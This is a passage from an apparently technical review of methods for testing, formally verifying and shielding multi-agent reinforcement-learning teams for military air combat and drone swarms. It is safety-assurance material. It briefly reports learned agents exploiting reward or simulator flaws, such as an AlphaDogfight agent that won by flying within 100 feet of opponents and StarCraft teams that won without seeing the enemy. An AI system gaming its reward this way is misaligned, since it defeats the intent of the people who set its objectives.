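In Speaker Listener with separate networks, the genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes. Random testing found 1,250 in 25,000 episodes, and the plain genetic search found 2,691 in the same number. DisQ is therefore most useful when each simulated battle is slow, as in a detailed combat simulator. With a very fast simulator, a tester may find more failures by running every episode.

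In Simple Spread with two agents, the average reward of the selected episodes tended to fall as the researchers raised the gap threshold, so a tester with little time could start with the largest gaps. But the size of the gap does not measure how badly an episode will go. In one flagged episode, both agents expected a return of around −40 and differed by only 4.5 points, but the team scored −83, about 40 points worse than either agent expected.

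### Where DisQ gave no gain

DisQ can miss failures that begin after the start of an episode. In the zombie game, what the agents do at the start hardly matters, and no method found many more failures than random testing. Most failures there, 63% with separate networks and 85% with a shared one, never produced a gap.

Even in Simple Spread with two agents and separate networks, where DisQ worked, only 22% of failures had a gap at the start, while 60% developed one later and 18% never had one. A tester who ran only the states DisQ selected would have missed most of the situations that lead to failure. It would be safer to spend part of the budget on the discarded states, because reweighting cannot recover failures from states that are never run.

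Checking for gaps throughout each episode would catch more failures but also raise many false alarms. With separate networks, a gap appeared at some point in 82% of the failed episodes and 38% of the others. Since failures were rare, only about one alarm in eight would have come from a failed episode. With a shared network, gaps were about as common in the other episodes as in the failed ones. Agents that share a network can differ only because they observe different things, and such differences may be harmless.

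DisQ's performance also depends on training, because Q-values are poor estimates early on. For some partly trained teams with a shared network, DisQ selected fewer failures than chance. In Simple Spread with three agents and a shared network, it still selected fewer than chance after full training, while the plain genetic search did very well. Gross and colleagues do not identify why this team size differed from the others. Testers would have to check DisQ against random testing on their own team before relying on it.

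### Why DisQ does not fit most air-combat teams

DisQ needs a separate value estimate from each agent, and the actor-critic methods common in air-combat research do not provide one. Gross and colleagues point out that agents trained with MAPPO, as one version of the Swiss commanders was, normally share a critic, so their estimates cannot differ. The actors produce only action probabilities, which do not show how good a situation is. Two pilots' policies might each choose "attack" with 90% probability even if one situation is promising and the other is hopeless.

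COMA also has a single critic for the whole team. MADDPG, another actor-critic method, gives each agent its own critic. The researchers suggest that testers could compare these critics' value estimates for the same joint action, but have not tried this. A similar comparison might be possible with IPPO if each aircraft had its own critic.

Some value-based teams are also unsuitable. VDN and QMIX combine the unit values to get the team's value, so the unit values are not separate estimates of it. A VDN team that expects 10 points in total might have unit values of 3 and 7 without any disagreement. The experiments covered only plain deep Q-learning, where comparing unit values makes sense.

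An armed force would also need access to the networks to read the agents' Q-values. If it buys a sealed product, it can observe only the agents' actions. Air battles often begin with the two sides far apart, when teammates may agree about everything. A check at the start is unlikely to predict a problem that arises ten minutes later, when two aircraft pick the same target.

### Gimitest and MASTest

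*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool for testing learned agents. It differs from MASTest in that it connects a test method to a simulator. It does this by wrapping the simulator's "reset" and "step" functions, so that a tester can set the starting conditions, add noise to what the agents observe, and log every action. It works with single agents and teams, and the Simula researchers used it to run the DisQ experiments. Gimitest supports PettingZoo, the interface that the UK team attached to *Command: Modern Operations*, so it might work with that wargame without much extra code.

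*Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MASTest, a search method specifically for teams. MASTest is designed to find failures that differ in how individual agents and the whole team behave. It changes agents' actions at critical moments and follows what happens. It found 50% to 500% more failure patterns than the comparison methods in StarCraft II, and 71% to 300% more in a navigation task.

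Because MASTest changes actions, some of its failures begin with a move that the policy would not have chosen. These failures are still useful for a real vehicle, where a damaged control surface or a late command could have the same effect, but they may not matter for a simulated enemy that never suffers such faults. DisQ does not change the agents' behaviour, and it skips episodes before they run, whereas MASTest has to run an episode before it can judge how new the result is.

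A tester could use Gimitest to run either kind of search, but would have to define what to search for by supplying the test oracle, the rule that decides whether a run has passed.

### Who decides what counts as a failure?

The DisQ experiments counted an episode as a failure if its reward was in about the lowest 5% for random episodes. This rule is convenient because every environment has a reward, but it means that about 5% of random episodes fail whether the team is excellent or terrible. Testers can use the rule to compare two test methods, but not to show that a team is good enough to use.

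The rule can also pass episodes that most people would call failures. In Speaker Listener, the moving agent ended up nearest to a wrong landmark in 64% of the episodes that the rule did not count as failures. This mistake was so common that the rewards in those episodes did not stand out. The rule also does not separate failures of teamwork from other failures. In Simple Spread with two agents and separate networks, fewer than half of the failed episodes included a collision, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a low reward does not show whether the agents coordinated badly or one agent acted badly.

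A more basic problem is that a test based on reward can't detect errors in the reward itself. Heron's AlphaDogfight program flew within 100 feet of its opponents and won. A search for low rewards would have missed those fights, but a check for breaches of a 500-foot minimum distance would have found them. The AGAMOTTO squad that averaged 8.2 points without killing anyone would also have looked fairly successful.

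Changing the definition changes which failures a search finds. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, searched for episodes in which the team members' rewards were very uneven, whatever the team scored in total. They measured this with Jain's index,

J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (N Σ xᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the total reward of agent i and N is the number of agents. If all agents earn the same, J is 1. If two agents earn 10 each and a third earns nothing, J is 400 / 600, or about 0.67. On average, FairTest found 221% more of these episodes than the best of four other methods, which included MASTest. That is partly because MASTest looks for a team that fails at its task, and a team can succeed while one member does nothing.

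Uneven rewards may be acceptable in a military team, since a decoy is supposed to take more risk than the aircraft it protects. But if the same drone always stays behind, the force has bought a drone it doesn't use. An algorithm cannot determine whether uneven rewards are acceptable in a given case.

The people who trained the team are poorly suited to make this choice alone, because they wrote the reward and may again overlook whatever they left out of it. If the team is a practice opponent, an instructor can judge whether fighting it taught the trainee a bad habit. Analysts who use the team as a simulated enemy to test a plan might count a win as a failure if the team won only by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. If the team will fly real aircraft, pilots and safety engineers would want rules about separation, fuel, boundaries and weapons, whatever the reward. They should write these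 rules before the tests, because it is tempting to excuse a strange manoeuvre after it has won.

When nobody can define the right behaviour, testers can use metamorphic testing, which compares two related runs. If they rotate a whole battle by 90 degrees, including the terrain and the wind, the team should win about as often as before. If they remove one enemy aircraft and the team does clearly worse, something is probably wrong. A team can pass all such checks and still fight badly, so the checks work best alongside explicit rules.

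Some requirements, such as keeping a sensible reserve, are hard to express in either form. Checking whether a commander did so takes judgement, and an experienced officer might be able to review a few dozen replays in a day, whereas a program can check 300,000 battles for aircraft that came within 500 feet of each other.

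## Explaining and formally verifying a trained team

Even a test of 300,000 battles covers only the situations that come up in it, whereas a formal proof covers every state that a model allows, including those that testers would almost never reach by chance. If a proof shows that two drones cannot collide in the model, nobody has to estimate how rare collisions are there. But the proof applies only to the model, so drones that never collide on a grid with perfect sensors and no wind might still collide outdoors.

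### Writing requirements in temporal logic

A proof needs a requirement precise enough for a program to check. "The drones should stay apart" doesn't specify how far apart or for how long. Engineers often write requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, where □ means "at every step from now on" and ♦ means "now or at some later step".

The rule that units never come closer than a set distance is

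□ (dᵢⱼ ≥ d_min), for every pair of units i and j

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The rule that another unit eventually takes over a lost unit's task is

□ (lostᵢ → ♦ coveredᵢ)

which means that at every step, if unit i is lost, some other unit is doing its task then or later.

The separation rule is a safety property, so a single violation breaks it, and engineers can replay the run that led there. The takeover rule is a liveness property, which no finite run can break, because the takeover might still come at the next step. To disprove it, a program has to find a loop in which the team returns to an earlier state without covering the task, and so could repeat the loop forever.

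The operator ♦ ("eventually") sets no deadline, which few commanders would accept. Engineers can instead write ♦≤60 to require a takeover within 60 steps. They can also write P≤0.01[♦ collision] to require that the probability of a collision be at most 1%.

A precise requirement can still be wrong. For example, the takeover rule as written fails for any team that could lose all its units, because no unit would be left to take over. The engineers probably meant it to apply only while at least one unit survives.

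### Probabilistic model checking

A model checker is a program that determines whether a model has a given property. In probabilistic model checking, the model is a Markov chain, a set of states with the probability of moving from each one to the next. If x(s) is the probability of ever reaching a collision from state s, then x is 1 in a collision and 0 wherever a collision has become impossible. In every other state,

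x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x(s′), over the possible next states s′

Take two drones that are either "apart" or "close". From "apart", the mission ends safely with probability 0.9, and the drones come close with probability 0.1. From "close", they separate with probability 0.98 and collide with probability 0.02. This gives two equations:

- x(apart) = 0.1 × x(close)
- x(close) = 0.98 × x(apart) + 0.02

The solution for x(apart) is about 0.22%. A tester would need thousands of simulated missions to estimate this figure well, while the model checker calculates it directly.

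Real models have far more states. One drone on a 10 by 10 grid has 100 possible positions, so six drones have 100⁶, or a trillion, joint positions. A program that handled a million per second would need almost 12 days to go through them all. If each drone's radio can also be working or broken, there are 64 times as many states, and the program would need about two years.

Many of these states may be unreachable, which makes verification much easier. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) modelled pairs of drones using variables such as position, speed and messages. These variables had about 9 million billion possible combinations for each pair, but a pair could reach only about 160,000 of them. Farooq and Iqbal also describe tools such as COOL-MC, which build the Markov chain by running the trained network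 in each state. The result then applies to the network itself, but these tools only work for single agents.

### Bounds on a network's outputs

A model checker cannot list every state when positions and speeds vary continuously. Another kind of program takes a range for each input, such as an enemy distance of 900 to 1,100 metres, and calculates the range of outputs the network could produce. If the score for "fire" is always below the score for "hold fire", the network never fires for any input in those ranges.

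Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification, because it covers one decision at a time. The time needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so many tools calculate looser bounds on its outputs instead. A loose bound can still prove safety, but if it includes an unsafe output, the network may or may not be able to produce that output.

To cover several decisions, the program feeds the range of actions into a model of the vehicle's movement, which gives a range of next states, then repeats the calculation. Any looseness in these ranges can build up with every step. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) gives an example with a tiny network that has a memory and two inputs between 0 and 1. Simple bounds put its output at no more than 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, although the output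 is always 0. The bounds are too wide because they treat two internal values as independent when both depend on the same inputs. An exact method avoids this error but takes much more computation.

A proof that covers all future steps needs an invariant, which is a set of states that includes every starting state and that the system can never leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system stays safe forever. Hosseini and colleagues used invariants to prove that one small network would keep a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely, and each proof took less than 12 seconds. For another small network, some of the checks ended without an answer. Hosseini and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can settle every question of this kind over an unlimited number of steps.

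Their multi-agent tests covered teams of two and four, with very small networks, over at most nine steps. The time needed grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. In BVR Sim, nine decisions would cover 3.6 seconds of flight.

Working backwards from a collision can give tighter results than working forwards. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, calculated which earlier states could lead to a collision, and so proved a simplified ground robot safe in a scenario where the forward calculation had failed. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) extends the idea to several agents by calculating the dangerous relative states before a mission. During the mission, a program can check whether the vehicles are outside that set.

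### What exists for one agent and for a team

A July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues found mature tools for verifying single decisions by one agent. Some either prove that a network never chooses a certain action within a range of inputs or find an input for which it does. Others map the whole region of inputs that lead to unsafe actions. For one collision-avoidance network, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method covered 91% of the unsafe region in 13 seconds.

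Guarantees that cover several steps are much rarer. Only three methods in the survey's main comparison provide them, and there are no standard benchmarks for those methods. Most methods also assume that engineers know how the environment will respond to each action, which is reasonable for a drone's flight physics but not for an enemy's decisions.

The survey treats verifying teams as an open problem. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, and many agents have a memory, so their actions depend on past as well as current observations. Engineers can check each agent separately, but Marzari and colleagues leave open when this is enough to guarantee that the team is safe.

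For example, each of the two vehicles on the narrow track might pass a check that it always steers firmly to one side, yet they could still collide. A proof can rule out a collision only if it covers both policies and how they interact.

### Distilling a network into a decision tree

Distillation trains a simpler policy, often a decision tree, to imitate a network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For example, one branch might make an agent turn away if the nearest enemy is within 3 km and pointing at it. People can read a small tree, and a model checker can handle its simple conditions.

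Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extended a single-agent method called VIPER to teams. VIPER works as follows.

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the states it reaches. The first round uses the network, and later rounds use the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would choose.
3. Give more weight to states where a bad action would be costly.
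4. Train a new tree on the data from all rounds, then repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

Running the tree is important because its mistakes can lead to states that the network would never reach. The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a), over the actions a

where V and Q are the network's value estimates. If V(s) is 10 and the worst action is worth 9, the weight is 1. If the worst action is worth −20, the weight is 30. A small tree can ask only a few questions, and the weights focus them on the decisions that matter most.

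Distilling each agent separately works less well when agents have to coordinate, because each tree learns to work with the original networks rather than with the other trees. If blue 1's tree drops the rule about when to cover its wingman's right side, blue 2's tree isn't trained to adjust for the change. MAVIPER therefore grows all the trees together, one level at a time, and predicts what the teammates' finished trees will do. Teams trained this way, with trees at most six levels deep, coordinated better in three simple games. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) reduces the computation needed by dividing agents into jointly trained groups, and reports performance comparable to that of the original networks.

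European air combat researchers are also interested in this approach. EASN's *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization* describes a method from an EU co-funded project that turns networks for multi-agent path finding into trees, which it calls "auditable rules". Whether people can audit them in practice depends on the size of the trees.

### The 2026 drone study

In June 2026, Farooq and Iqbal combined distillation with model checking. Their drones had 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20 by 20 grid, and could send each other any of 128 messages. Decision trees trained on the drones' raw observations matched the drones' neural networks on 78.2% of decisions. With hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, agreement rose to 97.9% for five drones.

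The researchers translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. A model of the whole team would have been too large, so they checked collisions for one pair of drones at a time and added up the results:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(i and j collide), over all pairs i < j

Five drones make 10 pairs and seven make 21. The sum of the pairs' collision probabilities is a valid upper limit on the probability of any collision, even if the collisions are not independent, provided that the probability for each pair is right.

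The five-drone team satisfied 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. It failed on capturing all three targets in time (43.8%, when the requirement was 50%) and on dividing into different roles (68.8%, when the requirement was 75%). Its collision probability was 0.3% per mission, against a limit of 1%. With seven drones, the collision probability was 0.41%. The check took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

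The 88.9% is the share of requirements the team met, not the probability that the team is safe. A team that collided constantly would fail the requirements on collisions and separation but could meet the other 16 and get the same score. A collision probability of 0.3% means about one collision in 330 missions, which might be acceptable for cheap drones but not for aircraft with people nearby.

The calculation also relies on estimates. Each pair of drones responds to the others around it, and the model represents those others by how often they behaved in certain ways in 1,000 simulated missions. Farooq and Iqbal put the resulting error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points over 21 pairs. They conclude that the total would still be well below 1%, but the error alone could exceed 1%. The seven-drone result is therefore a good estimate at best, and they acknowledge that they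 have not proved a conservative limit.

### From the tree back to the network

A larger weakness is that the model checker examined the trees, while the drones would use the networks. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case limit on the difference:

p_network ≤ p_tree + Hε

Here H is the number of steps in a mission, and ε is the share of decisions on which the tree and the network differ. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the limit is about 4.2, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. A drone's tree and network would differ on about four decisions in a full mission, and the limit is calculated as if any one of these could cause a collision. To keep the limit below 1%, the tree and network could differ on no more than about one decision in 29,000.

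The researchers therefore ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated missions and compared the results.

| Outcome | Trees, by model checking | Networks, by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the area | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum separation kept throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| All three targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety figures are close, but the simulated missions measure the networks' collision rate directly, without relying on the tree, so the proof adds little to what is known about that rate. In those missions, the networks captured all three targets only 48.2% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 73.8% task success rate the paper reports for them elsewhere.

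The trees are more useful for finding out why a team fails and for checking new conditions. All the results assume that the drones start at random positions. If an armed force planned to launch them from one truck, for instance, engineers could change the starting positions in the model and run the checker again. They would still need new simulations to test whether the networks behaved like the trees when the drones were clustered together. In the original tests, 68% of the disagreements between tree and network occurred where a drone had at least three neighbours within radio range.

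Engineers could avoid the transfer problem by running the trees on the drones, which is how Milani and colleagues intend their trees to be used. The loss in performance might be small here, judging by the 43.8% and 48.2% in the table, but the proof would still depend on the grid and the estimates of how neighbours behave.

Trees this accurate are hard to read, however, because each has about 1,800 decision points. Limiting the depth to 10 levels reduced the match with the network to 91.2%. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read only the 8 to 15 decision points that lead to likely collisions.

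Designers can also make a team easier to verify by limiting its messages to a fixed list before training. When the researchers tried two other methods, whose messages could take any value in a continuous range, the trees matched the networks on only about 85% of decisions, and checking took at least three times as long. The teams did about equally well at the task, so the restriction did not obviously hurt performance.

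### Swarms of any size

A proof for a team of six drones no longer applies when one of them is shot down. Parameterised verification tries to prove a property for every team size at once. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) does this by finding a number of agents such that, if the property holds for teams up to that size, it holds for all larger teams. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) searches backwards from unsafe states without fixing the team size. Its example is a robot swarm of unknown size attacking a position defended by a robot cannon.

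Those methods were made for agents that follow written rules. In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell allow each agent to include a neural network. They model a few agents individually and replace the rest with a single abstract agent, which records the states that at least one of the replaced agents is in, but not how many are in each state. The record is the same for ten resting drones as for ten thousand, so the model does not grow with the number of agents.

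This works only if the agents are identical and do not respond to how many other agents, or which ones, took an action. Many useful swarms do not meet that condition, including Farooq and Iqbal's drones, whose decisions depend on the number of neighbours in range.

Kouvaros and colleagues tested the method on a game in which agents lose health by guarding a colony and recover by resting, but all lose health if nobody guards. The network had one input and two layers of four neurons. The checker found that a colony needs at least three agents for two of them to be able to survive for three to five steps. This minimum is called an emergence threshold, the team size from which a property always holds. The result shows that some sequence of choices keeps two agents alive, but the agents may not make those choices. A stronger requirement, that the agents survive whatever they choose, failed after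 one step because they might all rest at once.

Even with such a small network, ordinary checks of six agents reached the one-hour time limit at four steps. The abstract model avoids adding agents one by one, but some of its checks still timed out at three steps.

### Explanations as evidence

Explanation methods try to show what drove a decision. They are weaker evidence than a proof because they usually cover only selected situations, and a person has to judge whether the reason is a good one. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts several of these methods to simulated air combat, to help planners and trainees understand the reasons behind learned tactics. Selmonaj and colleagues also present the separate levels of their hierarchical policies as a way to explain behaviour, although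 the frequency of each option describes what the aircraft did without explaining why.

Kitware's *MIXTAPE* describes a US Army-funded tool for examining learned wargame teams. One of its methods, reward decomposition, tracks each part of the reward separately. The same idea can be applied to a policy's value estimates. For example, the estimates for an aircraft might be 6 points from kills and −3 from its own loss if it attacks, and 2 points from kills and 0 from its own loss if it waits. Attacking has the higher total, 3 points against 2. If the penalty for losing the aircraft is 5 points, the −3 implies about a 60% chance of being shot down, ignoring discounting. A pilot who saw this might conclude that the reward gives too little weight to survival.

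MIXTAPE can also draw a policy as a diagram of states and transitions, and it can group agents by the activity inside their networks to show when they coordinate. Kitware found the diagrams particularly useful for understanding failures. Kitware's design process includes user studies, but its account does not include their results.

Experts could use explanations to check whether a team responds to the right things. For example, if an aircraft's decision to break off depended mostly on the time step, the team might have memorised its moves, like the StarCraft teams that won without seeing the enemy. An instructor looking only at the win rate might never notice this.

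An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the decision, and a convincing explanation may not be faithful. Agreement between a decision tree and the network it explains is only a partial test of faithfulness. The network might output a turn because a teammate sent a message, while the tree outputs the same turn because an enemy is close. If messages usually arrive when an enemy is close, the tree will match the network almost perfectly until an enemy jams the radio. Engineers can look for such differences by changing one input at a time and comparing how the tree and the network respond.

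Value estimates can be wrong even when the display reproduces them exactly. In one of the DisQ tests, the team scored far less than either agent's estimate, so a breakdown of those estimates would have explained an incorrect prediction. With PPO, a breakdown of the critic's estimate may not show why the actor selected a given action.

How much this matters depends on the use. An analyst studying a simulated enemy can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the simulator's rules, as with the aircraft that waited at the edge of missile range. Engineers working on a real aircraft can use an explanation to decide which situations to test or verify, but they cannot use it to establish that the aircraft will stay within safe limits.

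## Limiting what a team can do during training and operation

Engineers can keep an aircraft within some limits without proving anything about its neural network. They place a simpler component between the network and the controls to block any action that would break a stated rule, and they prove that this component is safe. They can also set limits during training, which make dangerous actions rarer but cannot rule them out.

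### A budget for harm

Designers can discourage collisions in training by subtracting points for them, but they have to guess how many. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) found in *GCBF+* that one learning method did well only within a limited range of collision penalties. With smaller penalties the agents collided more often, and with larger ones they often failed to reach their goals.

Constrained MARL replaces the guess with a budget. Each step has a cost as well as a reward. For two vehicles that must stay 40 m apart, the cost of a mission could be the largest number of metres by which they break that limit. Training then looks for the policy that

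maximises J_R, provided that J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the budget. Many methods combine the two in a single objective, the Lagrangian:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ acts as a price on cost. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

If the limit is 0.4 m, the measured average is 2.4 m and the step size η is 0.1, the penalty weight λ rises by 0.2. It falls again once the average drops below the limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that agents may break the limit during learning if λ is too small, and may learn too slowly if it starts too large.

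Limiting the average violation per mission still allows rare disasters. If the limit is 0.4 m, a team that comes 0.4 m too close on every mission meets it. So does a team that keeps the required 40 m distance on 99 missions and collides on the hundredth, because a collision is a 40 m violation. The designer could instead limit the average violation over the worst 1% of missions, but the algorithm would then have to estimate that average from 1% of the data.

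A multiplier that changes only between missions also cannot respond when a team uses up its budget halfway through a mission. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) compares such multipliers with penalties on energy use that change at every time step, for radio networks that must stay within their energy budgets on every run. It finds that the way the penalty changes determines how the network spreads its energy use over time. A drone team with a fixed amount of fuel faces a similar problem.

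When a team shares one cost, the algorithm also has to work out which unit caused it. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) trained three simulated robots to push a load past an obstacle. If all three receive equal blame when the load hits the obstacle, their corrections can conflict and leave them stuck. SafeDiSTL calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the load's clearance and divides the cost in proportion. If the effects were 3, 1 and 1, the robots would receive 60%, 20% and 20% of the cost. The table shows the results with one obstacle, averaged over six training runs.

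| Training method | Reached the goal | Never touched the obstacle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO without a cost | 76% | 10% | 9% |
| MAPPO with a multiplier | 34% | 33% | 7% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42% | 82% | 36% |

The ordinary multiplier tripled the share of runs without contact, but most of the gain came from runs in which the robots never delivered the load. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) describes this trade-off between safety and performance as typical of constrained MARL. SafeDiSTL did much better, but the load still hit the obstacle in 18% of runs, and the figure rose to 83% with three obstacles. It also needs a simulator that can calculate how each action affects later clearance, which is difficult when objects push against each other. A cost budget alone is therefore a poor safeguard when a single violation could kill someone.

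### Starting from doctrine

Designers can also use military doctrine to guide a team towards sensible behaviour. In *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements* (2021), US Army researchers Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues tried this with an envelopment, in which one group holds the enemy's attention from the front while another attacks from the side or rear. They set eight *StarCraft II* marines against eight controlled by the game's built-in program. Two hills divided the map, and the enemy attacked when a group crossed a sensor.

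The researchers trained ten models of each version for a million steps.

| Version | Use of doctrine | Battles won | Marines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning only | None; both groups start together | 70% | 2.4 |
| Separate starts | Starting positions | 91% | 2.1 |
| Separate starts, enemy alerted to both groups | Starting positions | 100% | 1.8 |
| Scripted approach | Starting positions and opening manoeuvre | 93% | 2.8 |

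Three of the ten learning-only models learned to do nothing, which made that version's average losses look low. When the two groups started separately and the enemy was alerted to both, all ten models learned the same unscripted ambush, in which one group drew the enemy past a hill where the other was waiting.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from doctrine. The learning-only team started in one place, so it had no group already in position to flank the enemy. Four of the 30 models that used doctrine also failed to win every battle, and the difference between four in 30 and three in ten could be chance. The scripted approach did no better than separate starting positions alone.

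The enemy was also easy to exploit because it dealt with groups in the order they crossed the sensors. The best learning-only model exploited this by retreating in a way that drew the enemy into concentrated fire.

Doctrine shaped only the start of each battle, because nothing kept the marines to the manoeuvre once the learned policy took over. This may be enough for a practice opponent that should begin like a real enemy, but a real vehicle needs limits that apply throughout the mission.

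### How a shield works

A shield checks every decision while the team is operating.

1. The policy selects an action.
2. The shield reads the current state and looks up the permitted actions.
3. If the selected action is among them, the vehicle carries it out.
4. Otherwise, the shield substitutes a permitted action.

Some shields instead remove the forbidden actions before the policy chooses.

Most of the work is deciding beforehand which actions to permit. An action can be harmless now but make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a vehicle that needs two steps to stop may be only one step from a minefield. Engineers therefore start with every state that satisfies the rule, then remove any state from which no action is certain to keep the vehicle inside the remaining set. They repeat this until no more states need removing. The remaining set is an invariant, like those used in formal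 proofs, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the vehicle inside it.

If the model of the environment is right, this guarantee holds for any policy, even an untrained one, so the shield can also protect the team during training.

### Shields for vehicles that act separately

Suppose two vehicles arrive at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge. Either can cross safely while the other waits, but they collide if both cross at once. A central shield would forbid only crossing at the same time. If each vehicle has its own shield and the shields cannot communicate, each shield must keep its vehicle safe even if the other one crosses. Each shield therefore permits only waiting, and neither vehicle ever crosses.

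*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with contracts. If one vehicle's shield guarantees that it will wait, the other vehicle's shield can let its own vehicle cross. Before training, a program checks all the guarantees in a contract together, so that no vehicle relies on a guarantee that another cannot keep. During training, the algorithm tries the approved contracts and favours those that earn the team more reward. It changes contracts only between episodes.

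The researchers tested this on six benchmarks. In three of them, separate shields could not enforce the chosen safety rule without such guarantees. In one of these three, two agents hold doors open while a third runs through. The rule requires that the runner always have a way back, so its shield has to keep it out of the doorways unless the others are guaranteed to stay at their posts. For the largest tasks, the program examined up to 12,001 contracts and approved up to 390.

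Shields also work less well when agents can observe little of their surroundings. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) tested shields that use only each agent's own observations. A shield fails when it cannot find any action certain to be safe. The table covers agents that moved at random on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles.

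| Agents | Range of view | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 73% | – | 27% |
| 2 | 2 cells | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 cells | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 2 | 0 cells | Permissive | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 cell | Permissive | 0% | 41% | 26% |
| 3 | 2 cells | Permissive | 0% | 2% | 53% |

Both shields prevented every collision, but the cautious one often did so by keeping the agents where they were. The permissive shield let the agents move much more freely if they could see far enough. An aircraft has to keep flying after its shield fails, whereas a simulation can record the failure and stop.

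Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small environments with a limited set of states and actions. A 16-cell grid with three agents is far simpler than an air battle.

### Run-time assurance and the trusted backup

Run-time assurance avoids listing every state by relying on a backup manoeuvre that engineers already trust. It has three parts:

- A monitor predicts whether the vehicle is about to break a limit.
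- A backup controller, simple enough to verify, can bring the vehicle back to safety.
- A switch hands control to the backup when necessary and returns it afterwards.

The switch has to act while the backup can still succeed. If an aircraft needs 800 m to turn away from a boundary, switching at 500 m is too late. The proof covers only the backup and the switch, so engineers can retrain the learned policy without repeating the proof.

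Military jets already use a form of this. Automatic ground collision avoidance predicts when an aircraft will hit the ground, then rolls its wings level and pulls up. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual system on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that AI agents have also flown. Their backup is a level 180-degree turn. The system continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began that turn now, and calculates h, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then blends the two commands:

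command = (1 − w) × pilot's command + w × backup command, with w = e^(−βh)

When h is large, w is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. As h falls to 0, w rises to 1 and the backup gains full control. The constant β sets how early the backup begins to take over. At βh = 1, for example, the backup supplies 37% of the command.

Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position. The system completed all 14 test points, but the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to commands.

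These flights show that the method can run on a fighter. But even if the 14 tests were a random sample of difficult situations, the failure rate in such situations could still be as high as 19%. The flights also involved only one aircraft, with a human pilot, so they did not test a learned policy or a team.

### Control barrier functions and the 40-metre rule

The margin h is the basis of a control barrier function, which limits how quickly a vehicle can approach danger. The function h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller has to satisfy

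dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α sets how quickly it may shrink. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the vehicle may use it up.

Suppose two vehicles are 60 m apart and must stay at least 40 m apart, so the margin h is 20 m. With α at 0.5 per second, dh/dt must be at least −0.5 × 20 = −10 m/s, so they may close at no more than 10 m/s. At 50 m apart the limit is 5 m/s, and at 42 m it is 1 m/s. If they always close at the limit, the margin after t seconds is 20e^(−0.5t) m, which is 13 cm after ten seconds and never reaches zero.

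If two vehicles must not approach each other faster than 10 m/s, a central controller could let one drive at 10 m/s while the other stood still. Vehicles that cannot communicate need a split agreed in advance, such as no more than 5 m/s each towards the other. If one vehicle is parked, the other still has to keep to 5 m/s, even though 10 m/s would be safe. The split also fails if only one vehicle follows it. If a vehicle from another supplier drove at 9 m/s towards one doing 5 m/s, they would approach each other at 14 m/s.

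The vehicles must also be able to brake hard enough. In this example the closing-speed limit initially falls by α²h = 5 m/s every second, so each vehicle has to slow down at 2.5 m/s². A heavy vehicle on mud might not manage that. Reducing α to 0.2 lowers the required braking to 0.4 m/s² each, but also lowers the initial closing speed to 4 m/s. Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with hand-written barriers that gave each agent half the allowance. With α at 0.1, many agents never reached their goals. With α at 1, the agents' controls reached their physical limits and more agents collided.

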